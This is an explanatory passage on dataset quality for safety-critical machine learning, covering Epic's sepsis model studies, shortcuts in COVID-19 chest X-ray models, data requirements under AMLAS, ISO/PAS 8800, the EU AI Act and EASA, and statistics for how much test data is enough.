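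Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC was 82% to 92% for the new version and 65% to 84% for the old one. The new version still achieved 80% to 90% on predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. This suggests that the first version's dependence on doctors' actions was a fault that Epic could fix.

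Most alerts are still false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, because the model's scores are unreliable before a blood count is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught there to 42%. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. In August 2025, over 100 organisations were still using the first version.

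TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a 2026 meta-analysis that found an AUROC of 65% for Epic's sepsis model. Epic reasonably replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

Epic's separate model for children has since raised the same dispute over how to define sepsis. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York, in which the model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases and 3% of its alerts were correct. Epic responded that its model and the study used different criteria for sepsis, and that another hospital had given children fluids faster after adopting the model. The article also reports that the model was right 99% of the time when it raised no alert, but sepsis was so rare in the study that a program that never raised an alert would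 do at least as well.

### COVID-19 in chest images

In 2020, many research teams trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. They needed images quickly, so they often took images of infected patients from one source and images of everyone else from another. The models could then use any difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis.

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020, of which 415 were relevant. Only 62 met their standards for documentation and method, and they judged none of the models in those 62 fit for use on patients in their current form. In one popular collection of images without COVID-19, all the patients were children aged one to five. A model trained on those images and on images of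 infected adults can score well by telling children from adults. Other teams risked leakage by merging public collections without realising that some images appeared in more than one.

These judgements concern how researchers built and tested the models, and do not establish that every model would have failed in a hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested that more directly. They trained networks on data assembled in the usual way. The networks' AUROC was around 99% on held-back images from the same sources, but fell to between 70% and 80% on images from other hospitals. Using methods that show which parts of an image affect a network's output, the researchers found that the networks relied partly on the patient's position, the edges of the image and lettering that radiographers had placed on the X-ray.

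DeGrave and colleagues point out that testing at a new hospital doesn't always expose such shortcuts. If hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a model that recognises this position will do well at all of them. But it would fail on infected patients who are still well enough to stand, for whom it might be most useful.

Developers can look for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* (2023) describes networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness, and have learned nothing about disease. If such a network can separate infected patients from the others, the dataset contains a shortcut. The researchers found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical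 professionals. The method finds only the kinds of shortcut that someone has built a detector for. Adding more images won't necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), because new images from the same two sources will contain the same shortcut.

### Why data work gets neglected

Teams working on COVID-19 were in a hurry, but similar problems occur in projects with more time. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people who build AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, road safety and catching poachers. Of these, 23 were in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. A "data cascade" is the paper's term for a data problem that causes further problems later in a project. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and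 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.

| Source of the cascade | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Messy or changing conditions in the physical world | 55% |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43% |
| Conflicting incentives among the people involved | 32% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 21% |

Some cascades took two or three years to appear. A drop of oil on a lens could cause a model trained on clean images to classify healthy tissue as cancerous. One team predicted where poachers would strike and learned that most past attacks were missing from its data only after patrollers disputed the predictions. Good records sometimes saved a project, as when another team recovered much of a rare set of ocean recordings because someone had noted the time of a lunch break.

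The interviewees mostly knew that data mattered, but they had little reason to spend time on it. New models lead to publications and jobs, while improvements to a dataset are hard to measure and rarely earn a promotion. University courses use small, clean datasets, so graduates have little practice collecting their own. Clients want a quick demonstration and resist paying for careful labelling. People who record data often gain nothing from doing it well. One health worker in India stopped bothering because the pay was the same either way, and some field workers made data up.

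The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who recalled a data problem, not the share of AI projects that failed. The researchers found interviewees through professional networks and personal contacts, asked them specifically about data quality, and relied on their recollections. Almost anyone who has worked in the field for several years will have had a problem with data. The figure also doesn't measure how often projects failed for other reasons, such as a poor choice of model or a product nobody wanted. The accounts of incentives are more informative because they explain why experienced people let known problems persist.

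### Did the data cause these failures?

Showing that a decision about data caused a failure would require changing only that decision and checking whether the failure disappears. None of these investigations did exactly that, but the COVID-19 experiment came close. Lettering on an X-ray has no medical connection to the virus, so the networks must have learned to use it because of how people had assembled the images.

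The 2024 comparison of Epic's first model kept the model fixed and changed only which predictions counted, so the choice of test data clearly accounts for much of the 87% score. It is less certain whether better training labels would have produced a better model. The second version improved, but Epic had changed the type of model and added local adjustment as well as responding to criticism of the labels. These validation studies also did not measure whether missed alerts led to deaths, and doctors often recognised sepsis without the model. Hospitals that installed the model without checking it on their own patients share responsibility for how long its weaknesses went unnoticed.

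The Tempe crash is the only one of these cases with an established death, and it has the weakest link to training data. The NTSB did not mention the system's training examples in any of its findings. Having few examples of people pushing bicycles might explain why the system's classifications kept changing, but that is a guess. Even with the same classifications, the system might have predicted the woman's path if it had kept her previous positions, and an attentive operator could have stopped the car.

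Better checks could still have revealed the danger before the crash. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed track to train its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. If it had also tested its software there by driving towards a dummy pushing a bicycle at night, with nobody braking, it would probably have seen the system fail to predict the dummy's path.

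## From 2019: Requirements for datasets enter safety standards and law

Uber's cars had often encountered pedestrians crossing the road outside crosswalks, but nobody turned that experience into a requirement for the software. Developers can likewise fail to set requirements for a dataset. Safety engineers work from written requirements, each of which they can trace to a hazard and check. From 2019, researchers worked out what such requirements might look like for data, and standards bodies and lawmakers then introduced their own.

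Data need requirements because a representative set of examples replaces a detailed written specification, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The rule "stop at every stop sign" covers a faded sign behind a branch, but a set of photographs may not include such a sign. A data requirement is a checkable statement of what a dataset must contain or satisfy, traced to a safety requirement.

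### Four properties of a dataset

Ashmore and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a dataset for a safety-critical component should have four properties:

- Relevant: the data match the behaviour that developers want in the place of use. A set that contains only German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads.
- Complete: the data include suitable examples across the conditions of use and their combinations. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the set is incomplete, because a model could learn the background instead of the animal.
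- Balanced: the data contain suitable numbers of each class, and of other features such as people's ages.
- Accurate: the measurements and labels are right.

Anyone can check a dataset's balance by counting what is in it, but its completeness depends on what is missing. For example, a dataset with 1,000 photographs of every sign, all taken in sunshine, is balanced but far from complete.

To make completeness more manageable, Ashmore and colleagues separate the inputs that arise in normal use from those caused by an attacker or a failure elsewhere in the system. For example, a fly on the camera lens is part of normal use, but a cracked lens is a failure. Developers can take photographs through a dirty lens, but they will probably have to simulate most kinds of damage. They can also search the data for large regions without examples, such as fog combined with a low sun, but only across features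 that somebody recorded. Ashmore and colleagues list how to measure completeness over the operating conditions as an open problem.

The properties can also conflict. A dataset with equal numbers of every sign helps a model learn the rare ones, but may make the model overestimate their probability, as with the artificial patients described earlier.

### Linking a hazard to evidence

The York method, AMLAS, gives these properties a place in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. It has six stages:

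1. Engineers take the safety requirements that came out of the hazard analysis of the whole system, and decide which of them the learned component must meet.
2. They translate these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness, and justify the translation.
3. They write data requirements, gather the data and check the data against the requirements.
4. They train candidate models, choose one and record the reasons.
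5. They test it on verification data that the developers have not seen.
6. They install it in the system and check that the original safety requirements still hold.

The process is iterative. If a model fails in fog at stage five, the engineers may have to return to stage two or three, revise a requirement and collect more images.

For the third stage, Paterson and colleagues divide the argument into two claims. The first is that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible, and the second is that the data satisfy them. Engineers can settle the second claim largely by inspecting the dataset, but the first rests on expert judgement and whatever statistical analysis can support it. A dataset can satisfy all its requirements and still be dangerous if they omit an important condition, such as darkness.

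### A stop-sign detector

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) worked through an example for BSI, Britain's national standards body. The component in the example finds road signs in images from a car's camera, and the hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction.

Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparing the car with a careful and competent driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs a car meets in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They then consider how many images of each sign the camera will take, and how far away the car must recognise the sign to stop comfortably from its highest speed on a bad road. These steps produce three safety requirements, which lead to two requirements for the model.

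| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Safety | Detect stop signs on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres |
| Safety | Report a stop sign that does not exist in less than 1% of frames |
| Safety | Place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Model | Achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Model | Achieve this across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obscuration and damage to the sign |

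Five data requirements follow. The example dataset has about 52,000 images covering 43 classes of sign, all from German roads, although the car is for the UK.

| | Property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Relevant | Images represent those from the car's own camera | The camera differs, but its performance is comparable and the resolution identical |
| DR2 | Relevant | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Staff removed images of other signs |
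| DR3 | Accurate | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Annotators had training, and staff checked a random sample |
| DR4 | Balanced | Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of examples | Staff merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5 | Complete | There are examples of every viable combination of conditions | Staff added synthetic images because heavy rain was scarce |

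Setting out the chain like this makes its weaknesses easier to find. Germans drive on the right, so most signs in these images will be on the right of the road, whereas most signs in Britain will be on the left. Comparing camera resolutions would not reveal this difference. Removing foreign signs satisfies DR2 but doesn't supply the British signs that Germany lacks, and the UK regulations cited in DR4 define far more than 43 signs. Merging the wildlife warnings evens out the class sizes by redefining the classes, so the requirement should have been changed too. Confusing a deer warning with a wild horse warning probably matters little, but the safety case should include that argument.

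The chain also starts without a figure for the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Neither Hawkins nor Paterson and colleagues, who use the same example, give one, so a reader can't check whether 95% of frames is strict enough. The omission is forgivable in an illustration, but a real safety case would need this figure because all the others depend on it.

### What a score of 0.90 guarantees

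Mean average precision combines several kinds of error into one number. A tester divides the area where the detector's box and the correct box overlap by the total area they cover together. If this ratio, called intersection over union, exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5, the detection counts as right. The tester then lowers the detector's confidence threshold step by step, which raises the share of signs it finds (recall) but usually lowers the share of its detections that are right (precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas over all classes.

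A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. This satisfies the requirement on the model, but the detector misses signs in 10% of frames, twice what the safety requirement allows.

The score is an even weaker guide to position. With the typical camera from the earlier example, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide is about nine pixels wide at 80 metres. If the detector draws the box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the ratio is still about 0.82, so the detection counts as correct. But a system that judged distance only by the sign's apparent width would place it nearly eight metres too close, when the limit is 1.2 metres. Maps and tracking over several frames can improve the estimate, but the score does not measure either of them.

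Hawkins recognises that engineers have to justify the choice of 0.90, and suggests showing that any box bad enough to fail the score requirement also fails the distance requirement. But safety depends on the converse, that any box more than 1.2 metres out also fails the score requirement. Otherwise the detector can pass while putting signs in the wrong place.

### Why more frames may not help

A car travelling at 30 mph takes about six seconds to cover 80 metres. In that time, a camera recording ten frames a second will capture the stop sign about 60 times, so a 5% miss rate per frame looks harmless.

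But, as with the pedestrian in a dark coat, misses tend to recur from one frame to the next. Suppose that 4% of stop signs are so faded or overgrown that the detector misses them in every frame, and that it misses each of the others in 1% of frames. Its overall miss rate is

0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 1% = 4.96%

so it meets the 95% requirement. A car that passes 50 stop signs in 1,000 miles would nevertheless fail to see two of them at all. A detector whose misses really were independent would meet the same requirement and practically never overlook a sign.

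The rate per frame therefore does not determine the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which the engineers set out to control. They could instead set the requirement per sign, for example by requiring the detector to recognise a given share of signs in at least five frames before the car has to brake. The test would then have to count separate signs, so 60 images of one sign would count once.

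### Counting the combinations

The fifth data requirement asks for examples of every viable combination of conditions. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obscuration and damage, which gives

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

Hawkins defines completeness as covering the relevant features for all classes of sign. With 43 classes, that makes 1,728 × 43 = 74,304 combinations of features and class. Even if every one of the 52,000 images showed a different combination, at least 22,304 combinations would have no image. The total of 74,304 is an upper bound on the number needed, because some combinations can't occur or aren't worth covering. On a looser reading, each combination of features can be covered by signs of any class, and there are about 30 images per combination on average.

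Averages are misleading here because bad conditions are rare. If 1% of images show heavy rain, 2% a half-hidden sign and 1% a severely damaged one, and these occur independently, the expected number of images with all three in a collection of 52,000 is about 0.1. Filling such gaps by driving further is slow. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values rather than every combination, which takes far fewer examples.

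The list of conditions is a choice, and Hawkins calls it simplified. It omits snow, which covers signs in a way that rain does not. Adding four levels of snow would raise the number of combinations from 1,728 to 6,912. Leaving snow out makes the dataset look more complete, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the list of conditions.

In the example, engineers fill the gaps with simple mathematical models of fog and with generative AI for glare and rain, and they inspect random samples of the AI's images. Inspection can catch an image that looks wrong to a person, but it can't show that the detector responds to artificial rain as it would to real rain. Ashmore and colleagues also counted this among the open problems.

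Separate staff then assemble the verification data, with extra images at the extremes and of difficult combinations such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. This set is good for finding failures, but it contains a larger share of hard cases than real driving does, so the model's score on it does not estimate performance on the road. The engineers also add increasing amounts of artificial haze and find that the model's score stays at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. They say they want a detector at least as good in fog as a competent driver. To show that, they would still need to find out what visibility in metres a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to, and how well drivers see signs in it.

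### The car industry's specification

Carmakers already had two main safety standards. *Review of the latest Developments in Automotive Safety Standardization for Driving Automation* (Debouk, 2023) explains that ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but whose design or technology isn't good enough. A detector that misses half-hidden signs has no broken part, so it falls mainly under ISO 21448.

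In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) extended both to AI with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It covers the whole development of an AI system, and its data chapter defines a life cycle for datasets: requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, with safety analysis throughout. Verification checks that the dataset meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. Developers must be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement, and must revise the dataset when they find faults in service.

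Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties that developers should consider: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence guards against leakage between training and test data. Balance, one of the four properties from 2019, is not on the list.

Abbaspour and colleagues judged how well three well-known public driving datasets (KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset) address each data property. All three explicitly address integrity, correctness, traceability and verifiability, but only partly address completeness and representativeness, which may be harder to document and more important.

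To find faults in a dataset before they harm anyone, developers can borrow a method from the chemical industry called a hazard and operability study. Engineers take each part of a plant's design and apply guide words to it, asking for instance what would happen with no flow or less flow. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest applying "no", "less" and "wrong" to data. For the stop-sign dataset, part of the result might look like this:

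| Guide word | Fault in the dataset | Possible consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No images taken at night | The car misses signs after dark | Collect night images, or limit the car to daylight |
| Less | Few images in heavy rain | The car sees the sign late, when it also needs longer to stop | Collect more, or make the car slow down in rain |
| Wrong | Boxes around only the visible part of half-hidden signs | The car misjudges where the sign is | Retrain annotators and correct the boxes |

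Guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in Britain adds the guide word "insufficient" and a "Goldilocks" property, meaning that the amount of data should be neither too large nor too small. Analysis with guide words is slow and depends on the people in the room. For example, it will miss snow if none of them thinks of it. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with other methods, such as fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to its possible causes in the data.

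A dataset requirement has to be both testable and connected to a hazard, but people may be tempted to settle for one that is only testable. Some of the examples that Abbaspour and colleagues give are very easy to test. One requires at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated, but 10,000 annotated images of the same empty car park would meet it. Another requires that pedestrians in the samples be at most 70% hidden. This limit keeps labels reliable, but it may also exclude a person who is just stepping out from behind a van.

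ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how much data is enough or what error rate is tolerable. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so each project has to make its own argument. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. The missing number at the start of the stop-sign example is a small instance of this problem.

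### What practitioners said was missing

Before the specification came out, people who would have to write these requirements had already explained why it is difficult. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. The researchers identified 17 challenges, eight of them about specifying training data, and sorted them into six groups.

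Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for how varied the data should be, or criteria for when the data were complete. One had been told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and didn't know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A requirement that images contain a road didn't specify what kind of road. Without answers, teams selected data by habits that had developed over time and that nobody had properly written down.

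Some of the obstacles were commercial. One interviewee's supplier would not share the details of a model, which made it harder to work out how the model might fail and what to monitor. Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies avoid such restrictive protection of intellectual property.

Five interviewees said that the safety standards used at their companies, such as ISO 26262, gave little suitable guidance on developing machine-learning models. ISO 26262 sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but prescribes only a process for software. ISO/PAS 8800 partly addresses this by explicitly covering completeness and giving developers a procedure for finding gaps, but it doesn't answer the question about darkness. The study is small, and contacts at the companies proposed the interviewees, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each problem is. The questions are still hard to dismiss,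 because they also arise in the stop-sign example.

### Deriving the operating conditions from data

A dataset can only be judged complete against a description of the operating conditions, and experts find it hard to write one for a complicated environment. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) propose deriving this description, the operational design domain, from records of past operation instead.

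Each record is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as altitude and speed. The method puts a bell-shaped bump around every point, with a height of 1 at the centre. If a_i(x) is the height of bump i at a new condition x, the method combines them as

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a_1(x)) × (1 − a_2(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

Two bumps with heights of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition counts as inside the domain if a(x) reaches a threshold, which developers set so that the domain excludes no more than, say, 10% of held-back records. If developers know that certain conditions are outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until a(x) is below the threshold there.

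Christensen and colleagues tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision avoidance system, for which the true domain was known. One part advises pilots to climb or descend, and the other advises them to turn. The method used 622,110 recorded states for the first part and 385,925 for the second. For both parts, over 99% of the test conditions it accepted were inside the true domain. But it recognised only 59% of the valid conditions for the first part and 46% for the second, because the records contained no states from large regions of the domain. The 10% limit did not prevent this, since the held-back records came from the same flights through the same regions.

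The method did much better than a simpler approach, which draws the tightest outline without dents around all the records and so includes any hole in the middle. In a test with a forbidden region, the simple outline wrongly accepted 55% of the points in that region. The new method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% when given examples of what to exclude.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a domain derived from records includes unsafe conditions that appear in them and omits valid conditions that do not. If a company has driven only by day, the derived domain will contain only daylight, and the company's daytime dataset will cover it perfectly. Checking the data against this domain is therefore circular and can never reveal that the data are incomplete. Something similar already happens informally, since one of the 17 challenges in the interviews was that the design domain depended on the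 data available.

The objection is less damaging if the derived domain is used to limit operation. Restricting a car to conditions like those in its records may be inconvenient, but it is at least cautious. It is also useful to compare the derived domain with one that experts have written independently, because their differences show where to collect data or ask questions. Christensen and colleagues present the derived domain as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, not as a replacement for experts.

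### European law

Standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but the EU's AI Act makes similar requirements law. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used, so a developer who trained on images from another country would have to show that the difference doesn't matter. Developers must also examine the data for biases and gaps and decide how to deal with them.

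These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
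| Systems built into products under the safety laws in section A of the Act's first annex | 2 August 2028 |

Cars and civil aircraft are in neither row. The Act lists their safety laws in section B of the same annex, and Article 10 does not apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under vehicle and aviation law. A carmaker could therefore sell the stop-sign detector in the EU without complying with Article 10, although new vehicle rules may later impose similar duties.

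The delay gives standards bodies time to define what "complete" and "sufficiently representative" mean in practice. They have been drafting prEN 18284, a European standard on the quality and governance of datasets. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a developer who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without such a standard, each developer has to interpret the words without knowing whether a regulator will agree. A standard that only required documents would make compliance easy to prove but do little for safety, for the same reason as a requirement for 10,000 annotated images.

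The Omnibus also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This matters for testing as well as privacy, because a hospital can't find out whether a model misses enlarged hearts more often in one ethnic group than another unless it knows which group each patient belongs to.

### Aviation

Aviation engineers normally gain confidence in software by tracing every piece of code to a requirement. They cannot do this with the parameters of a trained model, since no single parameter implements a requirement. EASA has therefore proposed an approach called learning assurance, which shifts much of the scrutiny to the data and the training process. Applicants would write requirements for data quality, trace data from their origin to their use, and keep the test data independent of the training data.

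EASA's guidance distinguishes completeness from representativeness, both of which can be called "coverage". A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and representative if its key characteristics have a distribution similar to that of the inputs in use. For example, a component might find the runway in camera images for an aircraft that makes half its landings at night. A dataset with 2% night images may be complete if those images include every kind of airport and weather, but it isn't representative. If half the images were taken at night but all of those came from a single airport, the dataset would have the right share of night images but be incomplete. An engineer who wants both properties may need separate datasets, because a single dataset that includes every rare condition in its natural proportion could take decades to collect.

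As Christensen and colleagues note, EASA also extends the operational design domain from whole vehicles to individual AI components. This helps set data requirements, because a component can leave its own domain while the aircraft stays within its limits. For example, an aircraft may be certified to land in rain conditions that are missing from its runway detector's training data.

In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on draft specifications based on this approach, which are one way the AI Act's requirements could come to apply to aircraft. The definition of completeness includes the word "sufficiently", so the applicant still has to propose how much coverage is enough, and EASA has to decide whether to accept the argument.

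## From 2020: Developers choose which data to add and ask how much is enough

An applicant who has to propose how much coverage is enough needs a way to base a safety claim on the amount of data. The simplest case is a test with no failures.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a component fails on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. Its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

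(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a detector finds all 300 stop signs in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. If it finds all 3,000 signs in a larger test, that upper bound falls to 0.1%. A perfect detector would get the same bounds, because when there are no misses they depend only on the number of signs tested.

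Medical researchers use the rule when they find no side effects in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to research on side effects, recommends first asking how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The same question applies when developers check for stop signs that a car missed.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and stronger safety claims would require far more driving.

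| Claim about the fleet | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone. Fleets have since grown. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported in October 2025 that the robotaxi company Waymo had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. At that rate, Waymo would have reached 161 million miles in early 2026, which is enough to test claims about injuries if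 the comparison is with people driving on similar roads. It would take Waymo another century at the same rate to reach 11 billion miles.

The bound is weaker for rare conditions. If a fleet drives 1% of its 275 million miles in snow, or 2.75 million miles, and has no deaths, the upper bound for snow is 109 deaths per 100 million miles, a hundred times the human average.

Software updates cause a different difficulty, because the miles a version drives are direct evidence only about that version. If a company driving two million miles a week replaces its software every four weeks, each version covers eight million miles. The bound for a single version is then about 38 deaths per 100 million miles. Engineers can combine the records of several versions only if they can argue that the updates did not make anything worse. That argument can fail even after extensive driving, since Waymo's cars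 had driven over 100 million miles when a 2025 update introduced a new fault around school buses.

### Covering pairs of conditions

The rule of three treats all cases alike, so testers also need to decide which conditions the cases should include. In the stop-sign example, where three features have four values and three have three, covering every pair of values takes far fewer images than covering all 1,728 combinations. Three pairs of features have 4 × 4 combinations, nine have 4 × 3 and three have 3 × 3:

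3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 183 pairs

Each image shows 15 pairs, so about 20 well-chosen images can cover all 183. But those 20 images can show at most 400 of the 847 combinations of three values. A detector that works in heavy rain with glare, in heavy rain with a half-hidden sign, and in glare with a half-hidden sign might still fail when all three occur together.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied how many conditions it takes to trigger failures in ordinary programs. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 97% of the failures they examined in medical devices, but only 70% of those in a web server. These figures may not carry over to learned components, which can get gradually worse as conditions combine.

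Coverage also counts a pair as present after one image, which is too few to estimate an error rate. To show that the miss rate for a pair is below 1%, testers need 300 independent images of it with no misses. Two features with four values each have 16 pairs, so the test needs at least 4,800 images, spread evenly across the pairs. Doing the same for every full combination would take 1,728 × 300 = 518,400 images. Pairwise coverage is therefore a reasonable way to find gaps in a dataset, but it is weak evidence that the component is safe.

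### Which recordings to send back

A fleet that drives two million miles a week at an average of 25 mph spends 80,000 hours on the road. With one camera per vehicle recording ten images a second, it would produce about 2.9 billion images a week, and annotators could label only a tiny fraction of them. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the usual response, a cycle called a data flywheel, in which developers find mistakes the model made in service, have people correct the labels, retrain the model and install it again.

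Developers first select data in the car, using triggers, small programs that save a clip when something specific happens, such as the driver braking hard or the camera and radar giving conflicting readings. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in a 2021 conference talk that Tesla had used 221 triggers to collect a million ten-second videos for a system that estimates distance and speed from cameras alone. In the talk, he did not compare these videos with the same number of clips chosen at random, so it shows that triggers can collect a lot of data but not how much they help.

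Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, estimated how common each object's features were in the existing data and chose objects with unusual features for labelling. Adding these improved the detector's score on rare objects by about 31%. The researchers distinguish rare objects from difficult ones. The model can learn a rare object, such as an oddly shaped vehicle a few metres away, from more examples. More examples don't help much with a difficult object, such as a distant car that returns only a few laser points, because it may be too ambiguous for anyone to label.

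Triggers can miss a mistake that causes no braking and no disagreement between sensors, such as driving past a stopped school bus. Unless a developer has written a trigger for that situation, someone outside the car has to report it.

### Removing near-duplicates

Much of the data that comes back is repetitive, such as hundreds of images from the same traffic jam. Developers can convert each image into features with an existing network, group the images whose features are close, and keep one from each group. Birodkar, Mobahi and Bengio (2019) used this method in *Semantic Redundancies in Image-Classification Datasets* and found that they could drop at least 10% of the training images in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, without losing accuracy. Video from cars probably contains much more repetition than either dataset.

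Two images can be almost identical except for the part that matters. With the typical camera from the earlier examples, a pedestrian 50 metres away is 34 pixels tall and perhaps 12 wide, which is 0.02% of a two-megapixel image. A method that compares whole images could easily treat an image of a child stepping out from behind a van as a duplicate and discard it. Comparing the detected objects as well would help, unless the detector missed the child.

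### Which images to label

In active learning, the model's own outputs determine which images people label next. The simplest version picks the images on which the model is most uncertain, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p_k × ln(p_k)

If a model gives a 50% probability that a shape is a pedestrian, the entropy is 0.69, and at 95% it is 0.20. But high entropy can mean either that the model has not learned the case or that the image is too blurred for anyone to tell. Developers can distinguish these causes by training several models and checking whether they disagree.

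| | Model A | Model B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred shape | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar pedestrian | 95% | 5% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The average prediction is 50% in both rows, but only the second row suggests that a label would teach the models something.

In *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) compared this kind of selection with human judgement, aiming to improve NVIDIA's detection of pedestrians and cyclists at night. Training on images selected by a group of models improved average precision three times as much for pedestrians, and 4.4 times as much for bicycles, as training on images selected by experts. These ratios compare improvements, so they don't show how many pedestrians the better detector still missed.

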